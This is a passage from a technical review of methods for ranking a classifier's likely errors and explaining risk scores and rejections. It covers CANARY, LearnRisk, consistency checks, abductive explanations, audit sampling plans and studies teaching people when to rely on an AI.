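For one CIFAR-10 classifier, Gogulapati used logistic regression to combine confidence and entropy with the distance between an image's internal representation and the average for its predicted class. Confidence and entropy together had an error AUROC of 0.924, and the distance alone had 0.822. Adding the distance to confidence and entropy made the ranking clearly worse, lowering the AUROC to 0.881.

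Combined risk did worse than entropy mostly among the outputs ranked least risky. The 5,000 outputs with the lowest entropy contained 8 errors, while the 5,000 with the lowest combined risk contained 34. When 90% of outputs were accepted, the totals were nearly equal, with 281 errors for entropy and 286 for combined risk.

A weight of zero on the distance would have kept the error AUROC at 0.924, so the fitted weights must have been bad for ranking. Logistic regression fits weights to give accurate error probabilities rather than to rank errors well, and the three-signal combination did have a slightly lower calibration error (0.019 compared with 0.026). The model also had only 76 errors to learn from. These results come from one training run and a deliberately simple distance, so other distances may do better.

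Shin and Kim (2026), in *A Canary in the Neural Mine*, tested which distances add information beyond confidence. They varied the part of the representation used, how distance was measured and which images were used for comparison. Comparing an image only with training images of its predicted class, instead of all training images, improved error AUROC by 5.6 points when the distance was used alone, but by only about 0.2 points when it was combined with confidence.

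Their explanation is that the classifier's last layer already uses the directions that separate the classes. A distance that depends mainly on these directions repeats what confidence has captured. They found more useful information in the rest of the representation. Their method, CANARY, extracts it in four steps:

1. Find the 512 directions in which the representations of correctly classified training images vary most, and remove them.
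2. Using what is left, measure the distance from the new image to its 100th nearest neighbour among correctly classified training images of the predicted class.
3. Compare the new image with correctly classified validation images. Its typicality is the share of them with a larger distance, and its confidence percentile is the share with lower confidence.
4. Combine the two percentiles:

score = *w* × ln(confidence percentile) + (1 − *w*) × ln(typicality)

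A lower score means a higher risk. The weight *w* is the one that gives the best error AUROC on ordinary validation images.

For example, when *w* is 0.9, an output with a confidence percentile of 0.30 and a typicality of 0.50 scores −1.15. An output with a confidence percentile of 0.35 but a typicality of only 0.02 scores −1.34. The second output therefore ranks as riskier, although confidence alone would rank it as safer.

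Shin and Kim tested five ImageNet classifiers on 77 kinds of shifted images, 385 conditions in all. The images included 15 corruptions at five intensities each, drawings and other renditions of objects, and photographs chosen because they fool classifiers. The table shows average error AUROC for three of the classifiers.

| Classifier | Confidence | TrustScore | CANARY |
|---|---|---|---|
| ViT-B/16 | 0.8537 | 0.8262 | 0.8545 |
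| ConvNeXt-B | 0.8531 | 0.8357 | 0.8576 |
| EfficientNet-B4 | 0.8318 | 0.8073 | 0.8406 |

CANARY matched or improved on confidence in 382 of the 385 conditions when measured by excess AURC, which is AURC minus the AURC of a perfect ranking at the same accuracy. By error AUROC, it did so in 379 conditions, and its largest loss was 0.0002. TrustScore's largest loss was 0.133.

The count is partly a result of the design, which gave confidence a weight between 0.70 and 0.95, so the combined ranking usually had to stay close to the confidence ranking. The gains in the table were small, from less than 0.1 to about 0.9 points, and were largest where confidence ranked errors worst. Shin and Kim checked this with two versions of the same network that differed only in the last stage of training. CANARY added 0.08 points to the version with better confidence and 0.42 to the other.

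On CIFAR-100, a score based on the distance to the boundary between classes beat CANARY for both networks tested, by 0.801 to 0.796 for one of them. On the ImageNet classifiers, however, that score fell as much as 0.066 below confidence. CANARY also misses errors on images that look typical of the wrong class in every direction.

### Does the output survive a small change?

Kalita and Singh checked whether the network's output stayed the same when the input changed slightly, rather than looking inside the network. They made six versions of every image, using a two-degree rotation, small changes in brightness and contrast, a little noise, slight blur and JPEG compression. Their consistency score gives equal weight to the share of versions that keep the label and to how little the confidence changes.

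On unaltered test images, this score ranked errors worse than confidence in every family of classifiers:

| Classifiers | Confidence | Consistency |
|---|---|---|
| Convolutional networks with a new last layer | 0.876 | 0.819 |
| Transformers with a new last layer | 0.891 | 0.855 |
| Networks trained entirely on CIFAR-10 | 0.920 | 0.904 |

The consistency score also took 8 to 15 times as long to compute. It adds little because a label is most likely to change when the two largest logits are already close, and confidence is usually low then. To check this, Kalita and Singh grouped images with similar gaps between the two largest logits. Within these groups, how far the changes moved the logits predicted errors with an AUROC of only 0.515.

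Averaging the confidence over several versions of an image worked better than checking whether the predictions for those versions agreed. For the CIFAR-10 networks, averaging over mirrored and slightly shifted versions raised error AUROC from 0.920 to 0.939. Monte Carlo dropout also averages several predictions, and in FD-Shifts the resulting confidence often beat confidence from one run. Averaging seems to be one of the more dependable ways to improve on a single confidence score, though it takes extra computation.

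Consistency did help when images were very noisy. The classifiers remained confident on these images even as their accuracy fell, and the consistency score beat the gap between the two largest logits by 0.05 to 0.11. Blur was especially informative, with an error AUROC of 0.878 compared with 0.753 for the gap. Blurring removes some of the noise, so an output that changes after blurring probably depended on the noise. But choosing blur as the test requires already knowing that noise is the problem.

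### Why the results differ

One reason some scores rank errors better is that they use information the classifier lacks or ignores. People designed the measures behind LearnRisk's rules, and DeepMatcher may have learned little from some of the details those measures capture. Confidence and TrustScore depend on what DeepMatcher learned, so they may miss those details. Most of the image scores take their information from the classifier itself, whose last layer has already used much of what distinguishes the classes.

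LearnRisk's results fit this explanation. It beat confidence by more than 0.10 in most tests on records, but by only 0.004 to 0.016 on tissue images, where its features came from neural networks. The tissue tests also had more classes and far fewer labelled examples, so the smaller gain may not be due only to the features.

The gain from a better score also depends on the classifier. If confidence already has an error AUROC of 0.95, no score can add more than 0.05. CANARY's gains were largest for the classifiers whose confidence ranked errors worst, and StaticRisk came much closer to LearnRisk on Songs when the classifier had more training data. In Kalita and Singh's tests, adding consistency to confidence helped most under the corruptions that made classifiers most overconfident (rank correlation 0.88).

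But a low error AUROC for confidence doesn't guarantee a large gain. On BRACS it was only 0.73, yet LearnRisk barely improved on it. Some errors on BRACS may be unpredictable from the image. In an earlier study that Gul and colleagues cite, three pathologists had F1 scores of 55% to 57% on the seven classes, and a neural network had 61%. If every image were equally ambiguous, even the true probabilities would have an error AUROC of 0.5.

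### The advantage of having labels

Unlike confidence and TrustScore, LearnRisk also trains on labelled pairs from the target workload. In the tests that used 10% of the pairs to train the classifier, LearnRisk received 20%. For DBLP and Google Scholar, that was about 8,300 pairs, compared with 4,100 for the classifier. DeepMatcher also used these pairs, but only for validation.

LearnRisk's advantage over TrustScore is even larger under distribution shift. When the classifier moved from Abt and Buy to Amazon and Google, LearnRisk scored 0.939 and TrustScore scored 0.548. However, LearnRisk could learn from labelled examples of the classifier's mistakes on the new products, while TrustScore had only the old products for comparison, so the difference reflects both the rules and the labels.

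An invented example shows how much labelled pairs could improve error ranking without any rules. Suppose a classifier in a new catalogue outputs "same paper" for 100 pairs, of which 40 are wrong, and "different papers" for 900 pairs, of which 9 are wrong. Suppose also that confidence is equally distributed in both groups and doesn't predict errors within either, so its error AUROC is 0.5. A few hundred labelled pairs would be enough to show that "same paper" is much less reliable. Ranking all the "same paper" outputs first would raise the error AUROC to 0.88.

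LearnRisk and Platt scaling can both learn this kind of pattern from the classifier's output alone, because they can treat the two classes differently.

Kalita and Singh measured the effect of labels more directly. They trained a model to combine consistency with confidence and tested it on noisy images. The table shows how much consistency added to the error AUROC, depending on the labelled images used for training:

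| Labelled training images | Gain from consistency |
|---|---|
| The same noise as in the test | 0.13 |
| Other corruptions, including other kinds of noise | 0.067 |
| Other corruptions, but no noise | 0.002 |
| Unaltered images only | 0.009 |

The consistency features were the same in every row, but they helped only when the labelled images showed a similar problem. A score that learns from labels on the target workload may therefore do much better than the same score without those labels.

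Chen and colleagues reply that LearnRisk needs very few labels. They trained the classifier on a fixed 30% of the pairs and varied the amount of data for the risk model. LearnRisk's error AUROC hardly changed between 1% and 20% of the pairs, and with 1% it still beat all its rivals. For DBLP and Google Scholar, 1% is about 414 pairs. When the researchers labelled the most ambiguous outputs first, 100 pairs were enough to beat the rivals on DBLP and Google Scholar. On Abt and Buy, 200 pairs made LearnRisk competitive with the best rival.

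This is a good answer to the objection that the method needs too many labels. It also gives the rules some support. If the classifier was wrong 2% of the time, 414 random pairs contained only about eight errors, which is very few for learning the weights of hundreds of rules. Much of LearnRisk's performance may then come from the rules' match probabilities, which it estimates from the classifier's training data.

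This reply is incomplete, because the competing methods did not use the same 414 labels, and some of them might also have improved with those labels. The test also involved no distribution shift. After a shift, the match probabilities still come from the old data and may be wrong, so the risk model probably depends more on labels from the new data. On BACH, where Gul and colleagues had 64 labelled images for training the risk model, LearnRisk's lead over confidence was only 0.004.

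### A comparison that could settle the question

Perera closely reproduced LearnRisk's results, so the reported numbers are unlikely to be wrong, but this doesn't change which labels the competing methods could use. MultiRisk is not an independent test of LearnRisk, because Qun Chen co-wrote both papers.

The comparison with HoloClean is the closest existing test of the rules, but HoloClean also combines its rules differently. Chen and colleagues tested it only on samples of 1,000 or 2,000 pairs because it was so slow.

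A fairer experiment would use one fixed classifier and give every trained score the same labelled pairs from the target workload:

| Score | Uses the new labels | Information about each pair |
|---|---|---|
| Confidence | No | Classifier's output |
| Platt scaling | Yes | Classifier's output |
| LearnRisk without rules | Yes | Classifier's output |
| Boosted decision trees trained to predict errors | Yes | Classifier's output and all similarity and difference measures |
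| Full LearnRisk | Yes | Classifier's output and rules made from those measures |

Comparing LearnRisk without rules to confidence would show how much the labels improve the ranking. Comparing that version to full LearnRisk would show how much the measures and rules add together. Comparing full LearnRisk to the boosted trees would test whether turning the measures into one-sided rules improves the ranking, since both methods would have the same information and labels.

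The experiment should also include a classifier retrained with the extra labels, because a user might prefer to prevent errors rather than detect them. Retraining changes the accuracy, so this comparison needs AUGRC instead of error AUROC.

A comparison of LearnRisk with boosted trees should use from about 100 to several thousand labels, with and without distribution shift. LearnRisk's rules are most likely to help when labels are scarce, because their match probabilities come from data the classifier's developers already have. With thousands of labelled pairs, boosted trees might learn the same patterns directly. If they ranked errors equally well, the case for LearnRisk would depend on whether its reasons are more useful to readers.

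## Whether the stated reasons are true of the classifier

A difference in years is a good reason to doubt that two records describe the same paper, but it may have nothing to do with why a classifier matched them. Whether a stated reason is true of the classifier depends on what kind of reason it is.

### Five kinds of reason for one wrong output

Suppose a simple classifier compares two catalogue records on four features, each between 0 and 1, and computes this score:

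*s* = 4 × title similarity + 3 × author overlap + 0.4 × venue similarity + 0.2 × year agreement − 4

A positive score means "same paper" and a negative score means "different papers". A reject option withholds the answer if the score is between −1 and 1. Suppose the records dated 1998 and 2001 have a title similarity of 0.9, an author overlap of 0.25, a venue similarity of 0.5 and a year agreement of 0. Their score is then 0.55, so the classifier labels them "same paper". This label is wrong, and the reject option withholds it.

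All five kinds of reason can apply to this output. The figures below are invented, and the row on concepts assumes that the catalogue includes scans of each paper's first page.

| Kind of reason | Example | What it describes |
|---|---|---|
| LearnRisk rule | The years differ, and only 4% of training pairs with different years were the same paper. | Papers in the catalogues |
| Error rule | When the classifier outputs "same paper" and the years differ, it is wrong 60% of the time. | How often the classifier errs |
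| Detected concepts | An image-text model detects a journal header on one scan and a conference header on the other. | The scans, according to another model |
| Error-prone group | The pair has similar titles but few shared authors, and the classifier is wrong on 25% of such pairs, compared with 2% overall. | How often the classifier errs |
| Sufficient condition | A title similarity of 0.9 and an author overlap of 0.25 are enough to keep the answer withheld. | The classifier's formula and the reject thresholds |

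Only the sufficient condition comes from the classifier's own formula. The LearnRisk rule would remain true if someone replaced the classifier with another one.

Error rules and error-prone groups depend on the classifier, but finding them requires only its outputs. Shakarian and colleagues do not assume access to its weights. A condition that accompanies errors also may not cause them. For example, pairs with different years might mostly come from a badly scanned collection, where garbled author names cause the errors.

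Whether detected concepts are the classifier's actual reasons depends on how the system uses them. ORCA and concept bottleneck models compute their output from their attribute or concept scores, so the attributes or concepts they list did produce the output. If a separate model detects the concepts, the classifier may have used something else.

### Explaining a withheld answer with a local model

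Artelt, Visser and Hammer (2022), in *Model Agnostic Local Explanations of Reject*, propose a way to explain why a system withheld an answer. It works with any classifier and any reject option:

1. Generate many inputs close to the one in question.
2. Run the system on each of them and record whether it withholds the answer.
3. Fit a small decision tree to these results.
4. Report the features that matter most in the tree, or a counterfactual, which is a small change to the input that would make the tree predict an answer.

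The tree is a local surrogate, a readable model that imitates the system near one input. For the catalogue pair, an accurate counterfactual would be "If the author overlap had been above 0.40, the system would have answered." But that answer would have been "same paper", which would probably still be wrong because the years would still differ. This kind of counterfactual doesn't show how to get a correct answer.

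To test whether the explanations named the right features, Artelt and colleagues added random noise to 30% of the features in three medical datasets and one wine dataset. They explained only the cases that the system rejected because of the noise. Across three types of classifier, the feature importances recovered an average of 18% to 58% of the noisy features, and the counterfactuals recovered 4% to 50%. These figures understate how well the explanations did, because some of the noisy features may not have contributed to the rejection and because the explanations were deliberately short, with counterfactuals that often changed only one feature.

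However, a surrogate can match the system's decision and still give an incomplete or wrong account of what led to it. For a random forest on breast cancer data, the surrogate reproduced the decision to withhold in every case, but its feature importances recovered only 18% of the noisy features. For a nearest-neighbour classifier on liver fibrosis data, the surrogate reproduced only 40% of the decisions.

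*An Interpretable Probabilistic Approach for Demystifying Black-box Predictive Models* (Moreira, Chou and colleagues, 2020) uses a Bayesian network, a graph of which variables depend on which, as the surrogate for a prediction. The network can show how features relate to each other as well as to the output. It is still an approximation of the classifier near one input, and the dependencies it shows may not be causal.

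### Proving that some features force the rejection

Explaining a linear classifier's result requires no approximation. *Concisely Explaining the Doubt* (Fernandes and Rocha, 2026) uses abductive explanations, which are sets of features whose current values guarantee the result, whatever values the other features take. Removing any feature from such a set would lose the guarantee. The paper's method, MINABRO, finds an explanation with the fewest features possible.

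To check a set of features, one holds them at their current values and lets every other feature vary over its whole range:

highest score = bias + (sum of weight × value for the fixed features) + (sum of the largest possible weight × value for the others)

The lowest score uses the smallest possible products instead. The fixed features force the rejection if both scores lie between the two thresholds. For the catalogue pair, the thresholds are −1 and 1:

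| Features held fixed | Lowest score | Highest score | Always withheld? |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | −4.00 | 3.60 | No |
| Title similarity | −0.40 | 3.20 | No |
| Author overlap | −3.25 | 1.35 | No |
| Title similarity and author overlap | 0.35 | 0.95 | Yes |

Venue similarity and year agreement aren't sufficient on their own either, so the smallest explanation is title similarity and author overlap.

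With four features, a person can check all 16 sets by hand, but each additional feature doubles the number of sets. MINABRO therefore uses an integer programming solver, which decides whether to include each feature and minimizes the number included. The solver can be very slow in the worst case, but it took an average of 0.17 seconds on 784-pixel images of handwritten digits. Explaining an accepted answer is easier because the score has to stay on the right side of only one threshold.

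The proof covers the rejection rule, but it doesn't show whether the withheld answer was wrong. The system withheld 34 of 171 answers in Fernandes and Rocha's breast cancer test. Their accuracy figures imply that 25 of these would have been right, and the proofs are just as valid for those 25 as for the other nine.

The proof also assumes that each feature can take any value in its range independently of the others. If some combinations never occur in practice, the explanation may include more features than it needs. Fernandes and Rocha plan to apply the method to neural networks through local linear surrogates, but the proof would then hold for the surrogate, not the network.

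Some of these explanations are too long to be useful. On a diabetes dataset with eight features, every explanation of a rejection included all eight. The rejection zone was only 0.08 wide, so letting even one feature vary could move the score out of it. For one handwritten digit, the explanation contained 417 of the 784 pixels, and the pixels in such an explanation can lie outside the visible strokes.

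Anchors, an older method that relies on sampling, gives much shorter explanations but doesn't guarantee that they are true. For accepted credit card transactions, its explanations named 0.19 features on average. Nearly all the transactions belonged to one class, so a rule with no conditions often reached the required precision of 95%.

### Whether a person can read and check the reasons

Liu and Mazumder (2025), in *MOSS*, suggest that people can audit a set of fewer than about 20 rules by hand, but LearnRisk uses hundreds. A reviewer looking at one pair needs only the rules that apply to it, and can easily check, for example, whether the years differ. Auditing the whole risk model is much harder, because the effect of each rule depends on the weights of the other rules that apply.

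Overlapping rules make the weights harder to interpret. In the earlier LearnRisk example, the year rule had a weight of 0.4 and contributed 83% of the expected chance of error. Suppose another rule, "the years and the volume numbers differ", always applied to the same pairs and had the same match probability. Splitting the weight equally between them would leave the expected chance of error unchanged, but each rule would contribute only 41%. The ranking would hardly change, so we could not tell from the training data which split was right.

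MultiRisk is a real example of the same problem. On the original BRACS images, Gul and colleagues got the same error AUROC whether they weighted the rules with attention or with fixed weights, even though the two weightings can give different reasons for the same output.

A MultiRisk rule about the distance to a class centre reads like a reason, but a pathologist can't check it by looking at the slide. It also doesn't explain how the classifier reached its output, because the distance comes from other networks. The rules about nearest neighbours would be easier to check if the system showed the neighbouring images.

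### Whether the same reasons return on new data

Retraining can change a model's rules even when its performance stays almost the same. *Interpretable and Fair Boolean Rule Sets via Column Generation* (2021) gives an example from COMPAS, a dataset about whether criminal defendants reoffend. Two rule sets trained on different splits of the data performed almost identically but had no rule in common. The first set predicted that a 30-year-old man with five prior offences and a risk marker called "score factor" would reoffend, while the second predicted that he would not, because it required at least ten prior offences to predict reoffending for a man of his age.

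Such instability is common. Bénard, Biau and colleagues (2019), in *SIRUS*, note that removing only 2–3% of the training data can produce a quite different decision tree. RuleFit, which selects rules from many trees, can produce different rules from the same data because it builds the trees partly at random. Their method, SIRUS, allows only a few possible thresholds for each feature and keeps the rules that appear most often across many trees.

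Liu and Mazumder compared these methods with their own, MOSS, which selects rules for both stability and accuracy. They used each method to select nine rules for predicting a number in a galaxy dataset, and repeated this on five splits of the data. R² measures how much of the variation the rules account for, with a maximum of 1.

| Method | Rules that appeared in all five splits | Average R² |
|---|---|---|
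| RuleFit | 0 | 0.85 |
| SIRUS | 2 | 0.74 |
| MOSS | 4 | 0.83 |

MOSS gave up little accuracy for its stability in this example, but more than half of its rules still varied between splits.

LearnRisk's search for rules tries every measure instead of sampling at random, so the same data should give the same rules. A new sample of data could change a threshold or replace one rule with another, but Chen and colleagues did not test this. Such a change would make it harder to believe that the rule with the largest contribution is *the* reason for a high risk, though it would not make the year rule false, because each rule is a separate claim about matches and non-matches.

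### Changing the named feature

The most direct way to test whether a feature caused a result is to change the feature and run the system again. Changing 2001 to 1998 in the catalogue example raises the linear classifier's score from 0.55 to 0.75, but the label is still "same paper" and the system still withholds it. The differing years therefore caused neither the label nor the rejection.

The same change does affect LearnRisk. In the earlier example, removing the year rule lowers the risk from 0.52 to about 0.23 if no other rule takes its place. The differing years are therefore a faithful reason for the risk score but not for the classifier's label.

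In *Leveraging Sparse Linear Layers for Debuggable Deep Networks*, Wong, Santurkar and Mądry (2021) ran such tests inside a network. The last layer of their ImageNet classifier combined 2,048 learned features for each class. They replaced it with a sparse layer that used 20 to 30 per class, which lowered accuracy from 74.0% to 72.2%. For over 30% of the new classifier's errors, setting a single feature to zero corrected the output. This is strong evidence that the feature was a cause of the error, but most errors could not be corrected this way.

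The researchers then showed people the misclassified images together with pictures that represented the features. People judged the feature responsible for the error to be present in 71% of the images, compared with 17% for a randomly chosen feature, so they could recognize many of the features that had caused the errors.

A list of important features can mislead. With the original layer, accuracy was 58% when the researchers kept only the ten features with the largest weights for each class, and 55% when they removed those ten and kept the rest. The ten features were therefore far from a complete account of the outputs. With the sparse layer, the corresponding figures were 70% and 11%.

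Wong and colleagues also changed inputs to a classifier of toxic comments. The sparse version appeared to treat words for identity groups as evidence that a comment was not toxic. Adding "christianity" to the end of toxic comments changed 74% of the sparse version's outputs to "not toxic". The same addition changed 62% of the original classifier's outputs, so this reason was largely true of the original too.

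Without a test like this, a concept may accompany the classifier's prediction without causing it. Wong and colleagues point out this problem with concept-based explanations. CB-SLICE is a partial exception because it scores each concept by the effect of changing it.

### The argument for using a readable classifier

Cynthia Rudin, a computer scientist, argued in 2019 that people who make high-stakes decisions should use interpretable models instead of explaining complex ones. She reasoned that a separate explanation cannot agree with a complex model everywhere, because it would then be an equivalent model and nobody would need the original. The explanation must therefore be wrong about the model in some cases, and its readers don't know which. She also argued that simple models are often about as accurate as complex ones when the data has meaningful features. Many different models usually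 fit the same data almost equally well, so there is a good chance that at least one of them is readable.

The argument that explanations must sometimes be wrong applies to surrogates, such as Artelt and colleagues' decision trees, but not to abductive explanations. These describe only a small part of the classifier's behaviour, but they are exactly true of the output they explain.

How much accuracy a readable model loses depends on the data. Bénard and colleagues predicted the survival of *Titanic* passengers with seven short rules, reaching an AUROC of 0.83. A random forest reached 0.87 but needed about 10,000 operations per prediction. Readable models are harder to build for photographs, which don't come with meaningful features. Even Wong and colleagues' sparse layer depends on learned features that people still have to interpret.

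When many models are equally good, at least one is more likely to be readable. But the choice among readable models can depend on how someone happened to split the data, as the two COMPAS rule sets show.

A readable formula is also easy to misinterpret, because the feature with the largest weight may not be the one that guarantees a particular output. *Logic-based Explanations for Linear Support Vector Classifiers with Reject Option* (Rocha Filho, Rocha and colleagues, 2024) gives the example of a classifier with the score −0.8*f*₁ + 2*f*₂ + 0.05, which outputs the positive class when the score is above zero. Both features range from 0 to 1, and *f*₂ has the larger weight. But when *f*₁ is 0.0526 and *f*₂ is 0.3, the value of *f*₁ alone guarantees the positive output. The output stays positive for every possible value of *f*₂, while raising *f*₁ to 1 makes it negative.

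Readable classifiers also make mistakes. An engineer can easily read the catalogue classifier's formula and see that it gives the years too little weight. But a reviewer who wants to know whether the classifier is wrong about a particular pair still needs evidence about the two papers.

### Grounds for doubt without a cause

This need for evidence is the main argument for giving reasons that don't explain the classifier. An accountant has good reason to return an invoice whose total doesn't match its items, even without knowing what caused the mismatch. Similarly, a librarian can question a match between two records whose years differ without knowing how the classifier works. The abductive explanation is true of the classifier, but it helps the librarian less in deciding whether the two records describe the same paper.

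The defence is stronger for LearnRisk's year rule than for most error-prone groups. Differing years are direct evidence about the papers, and the librarian can check whether one was mistyped. A high error rate on records from a particular collection also justifies a check, but doesn't suggest what to look for in the pair.

An engineer who wants to fix the classifier needs to know what causes its errors. In an earlier example, the classifier was wrong on 25% of pairs with a missing year. Suppose an engineer fills in the years and runs the classifier again, but the error rate on those pairs stays at 25%. Then the missing years did not cause the errors. The cause might instead be that the same records abbreviate the authors' names.

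A reason should claim only what the evidence supports. LearnRisk's rule supports "The years differ, so these are probably different papers", but not "The classifier made a mistake because the years differ". Testing the second claim would require changing the year and checking whether the classifier's output changes.

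## Whether scores and reasons help people audit outputs

Someone auditing a classifier may want to correct as many wrong outputs as possible, or to find out whether the whole system is good enough to use. A risk score is well suited to correcting outputs because it shows where errors are likely. It can mislead someone judging the whole system, because the riskiest outputs are not typical of the rest.

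### Choosing which outputs to check

Suppose 500 of 10,000 outputs are wrong and a reviewer has time to check 1,000. Checking at random would find about 50 errors. If 60% of the errors are among the 1,000 outputs with the highest risk scores, checking those would find 300 and leave 200 among the other 9,000.

If a check takes 2 minutes and a missed error wastes 20, as in the catalogue example, the 1,000 checks take 2,000 minutes. Random checks would save only 1,000 minutes of repairs, so they would not be worth doing for that purpose. Checking the riskiest outputs would save 6,000 minutes. The remaining 9,000 outputs would have an expected repair time of 0.44 minutes each, so checking all of them would waste time, though some just below the cut-off might still be worth checking.

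This calculation assumes that the reviewer always recognises an error. If the reviewer instead caught 80% of the errors and wrongly reversed 2% of the correct outputs, checking the riskiest tenth would fix 240 errors and create 14 new ones. A reviewer who trusted the score so much that they reversed every flagged output would fix 300 errors and create 700, raising the catalogue's total from 500 to 900.

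At this stage, a stated reason could help the reviewer catch more errors and save time by pointing to the field that needs checking. If it raised the share of errors caught from 80% to 90%, the reviewer would fix another 30. In this example, though, the score helps much more than the reason, because it raises the number of errors the reviewer sees from 50 to 300.

Chen and colleagues tested this use of risk on record matching in the 2018 work that introduced the score later called StaticRisk. They trained a support vector machine, which draws a boundary between matches and non-matches, on only 1% of the pairs from DBLP and Google Scholar. It reached a precision of 0.917 and a recall of 0.875. If those figures hold for the whole dataset, it mislabeled about one pair in 40. On the Abt and Buy products, the classifier found only a third of the true matches.

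For any given number of checks, choosing pairs by risk score uncovered more mislabelled pairs than choosing them by the classifier's own probability or by a standard measure of its uncertainty. The advantage grew over the early checks, then shrank as fewer errors remained. The other two methods did about equally well, which makes sense because both depend on the same estimate.

Chen and colleagues also compared two ways to use the same number of human labels. One was to correct the riskiest outputs without retraining the classifier. The other was active learning, which chooses pairs for a person to label and retrains the classifier on them. After the first few rounds, correcting the riskiest outputs gave a considerably higher F1 score, because more training data soon stopped improving the classifier much.

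These results support using the score to choose pairs, but they are not evidence about reviewers. The paper describes no human participants, so the datasets' known labels probably stood in for a reviewer who never makes mistakes. The experiments did not test whether showing someone the features behind a risk score would improve their decisions.

### Judging the system as a whole

In the example with 10,000 outputs, 30% of the checked outputs are wrong, but the true error rate is 5%. Dividing the 300 errors found by all 10,000 outputs gives 3%, which is too low because it counts every unchecked output as correct. The reviewer cannot tell how far off the 30% and 3% figures are without checking some of the outputs scored as safe.

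One solution is to reserve part of the budget for a random sample of the other outputs. The total can then be estimated as follows:

estimated errors = errors found among the riskiest outputs + (error rate in the random sample) × (number of outputs outside the riskiest group)

Suppose the reviewer checks the 800 riskiest outputs and finds 275 errors, then checks 200 of the remaining 9,200 at random and finds 5. The estimated total is 275 + (5/200) × 9,200 = 505 errors, close to the true 500. The table compares this plan with using one method for all 1,000 checks.

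| Use of 1,000 checks | Errors found, on average | Standard error of the estimated total |
|---|---|---|
| All at random | 50 | 65 |
| 800 riskiest, 200 at random from the rest | 280 | 100 |
| 1,000 riskiest | 300 | No valid estimate |

The mixed plan finds only 20 fewer errors than checking by risk alone. Its estimate of the number of errors is rough, with a 95% interval of about 300 to 700, but precise enough to rule out an error rate of 10%.

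Without a random sample, it is also hard to tell whether a system is improving. If reviewers check only the riskiest tenth of outputs and find 300 errors one month and 200 the next, the classifier may have become more accurate. Or it may have made 500 errors in both months, with 60% of them in the riskiest tenth the first month and 40% the second.

This kind of review can miss errors with low risk scores indefinitely. Suppose one library's records contain wrong publication years that happen to agree with those of other papers, causing 100 confident false matches. A risk model that relies on differing years would give these matches low scores, so reviewers who check only the riskiest outputs would never see them. Retraining the risk model on the reviewers' findings would not help, because the findings would include no errors of this kind. If all 100 were among the 9,200 lower-risk outputs,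 a random sample of 200 of those outputs would have an 89% chance of including at least one.

An overall error rate doesn't show where a classifier fails, so an auditor can look for error slices, which are groups of cases the classifier gets wrong unusually often. The chest X-ray framework of Liu and colleagues lets an outside auditor do this without the classifier's training data, but the auditor still needs enough labelled cases from the weak group. In the test with wrong labels, that group made up only 20% of the test images, and raising its share to 30% improved the results for every kind of input.

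Liu and colleagues did not test whether auditors understood the slice descriptions. People formed better hypotheses from Domino's clusters, which suggests that slices can help people understand a system's weaknesses. But forming a correct hypothesis about a group is a different task from deciding whether a particular output is wrong.

### Teaching people when to rely on an AI

*Effective Human-AI Teams via Learned Natural Language Rules and Onboarding* (Mozannar, Lee and colleagues, 2023) tests whether written rules help people with individual decisions. The rules describe situations, such as driving on an uncongested highway at night, in which a person should use an AI's answer or ignore it.

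The method looks for groups of cases in which people's usual reliance on the AI leads to avoidable errors. The gain from a rule is

gain = (errors people make with their usual habits) − (errors they would make by following the rule)

Suppose people usually ignore the AI on 100 night-time images and get 30 wrong, while the AI gets only 10 wrong. A rule to use the AI on these images would have a gain of 20. A language model then describes each group. To make the description more precise, the method finds cases outside the group that fit the description and cases inside the group that don't, and asks the language model to revise the description using these cases.

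People learn the rules through short lessons. In each lesson, a person answers an example with the AI's output on screen, then finds out whether they and the AI were right. They then see the rule, more examples from the group, and how accurate people and the AI are on that group. At the end, they repeat the lessons they got wrong.

Mozannar and colleagues recruited 50 people online for each experimental group. In one task, each participant judged whether blurred road images contained a traffic light, with 20 images per condition. In the other, each participant answered 15 multiple-choice questions per condition with help from GPT-3.5, a language model far weaker than current ones. In some conditions, when a case fell under a rule, participants also saw a recommendation to use or ignore the AI and a description of the group of cases the rule covered.

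| Condition | Traffic lights: accuracy | Seconds per image | Questions: accuracy | Seconds per question |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AI alone | 79.0% | – | 72.9% | – |
| Person alone | 78.5% | 5.4 | 52.8% | 30.6 |
| Person with AI | 77.2% | 7.8 | 75.0% | 23.6 |
| With AI and lessons | 82.6% | 5.9 | 74.4% | 21.0 |
| With AI and recommendations | 81.4% | 8.7 | 69.8% | 29.5 |
| With AI, lessons and recommendations | 79.9% | 7.6 | 73.7% | 22.9 |

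On traffic lights, the lessons raised accuracy by 5.4 percentage points over working with the AI alone. This was the only significant improvement over that condition (p = 0.042 after correction for multiple comparisons). People who had taken the lessons also answered faster.

The lessons had no measurable effect on accuracy on the questions. Mozannar and colleagues suggest that there was less to gain because the AI was so much better than the participants and its answers already came with one-sentence explanations. Some of these explanations contained caveats, such as that the question did not specify which president it was about. Participants could treat these caveats as warnings without having learned any rules.

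The recommendations did not significantly improve results on either task. When shown without lessons, they lowered accuracy on the questions by 5.2 points, though not significantly after correction (p = 0.10), and added about 6 seconds per question. A rule that people learn in advance may therefore be more useful than one they have to read beside each case.

The traffic-light result is weaker evidence that the rules themselves helped. Another group took simpler lessons, which used examples from Domino's clusters and told participants whether their answers were right, but showed no rules. This group's accuracy was 80.4%. Mozannar and colleagues point out that this was not significantly better than working with the AI alone, and conclude that practice does not fully explain the benefit of their own lessons. But the 2.2-point difference between the two kinds of lessons has a standard error of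 about 1.9 points, so it could easily be due to chance. The simpler lessons also used different groups of images, so even a clear difference would not have isolated the effect of reading the rules.

### The effect of the score and the effect of the reason

The traffic-light participants who worked with the AI saw its prediction, a box around the suspected traffic light, and a confidence score. They did no better than when they worked alone. The confidence score was evidently not enough to make the AI's help useful, but the experiment cannot show what the score contributed, because no condition showed people the prediction without it.

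The effect of the reasons is also hard to isolate. Every recommendation combined advice to use or ignore the AI with a description of the group, so the results don't show whether the description helped, distracted people or made no difference.

People may also have relied too much on the AI. Mozannar and colleagues recorded how often people pressed a button to accept its answer. On traffic lights, people accepted it in 16.5% of cases without lessons, 25.5% with lessons, and a reported 66.5% with both lessons and recommendations. Accuracy with both was 2.7 points lower than with lessons alone. If the 66.5% figure is correct, the recommendations made people accept many more of the AI's answers without improving accuracy. But the figure is so far above the others that it may be a misprint, and the paper does not discuss it.

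Mozannar and colleagues conclude from several earlier studies that a person working with an AI usually does no better than the more accurate of the two would alone, even when the AI explains its answers. This may be because people expect too much of the AI, or because checking an explanation can take more effort than it saves and many explanations don't help people verify the answer at all. In one study they cite, though, people predicted incomes more accurately when they saw estimates of both the AI's confidence and their own.

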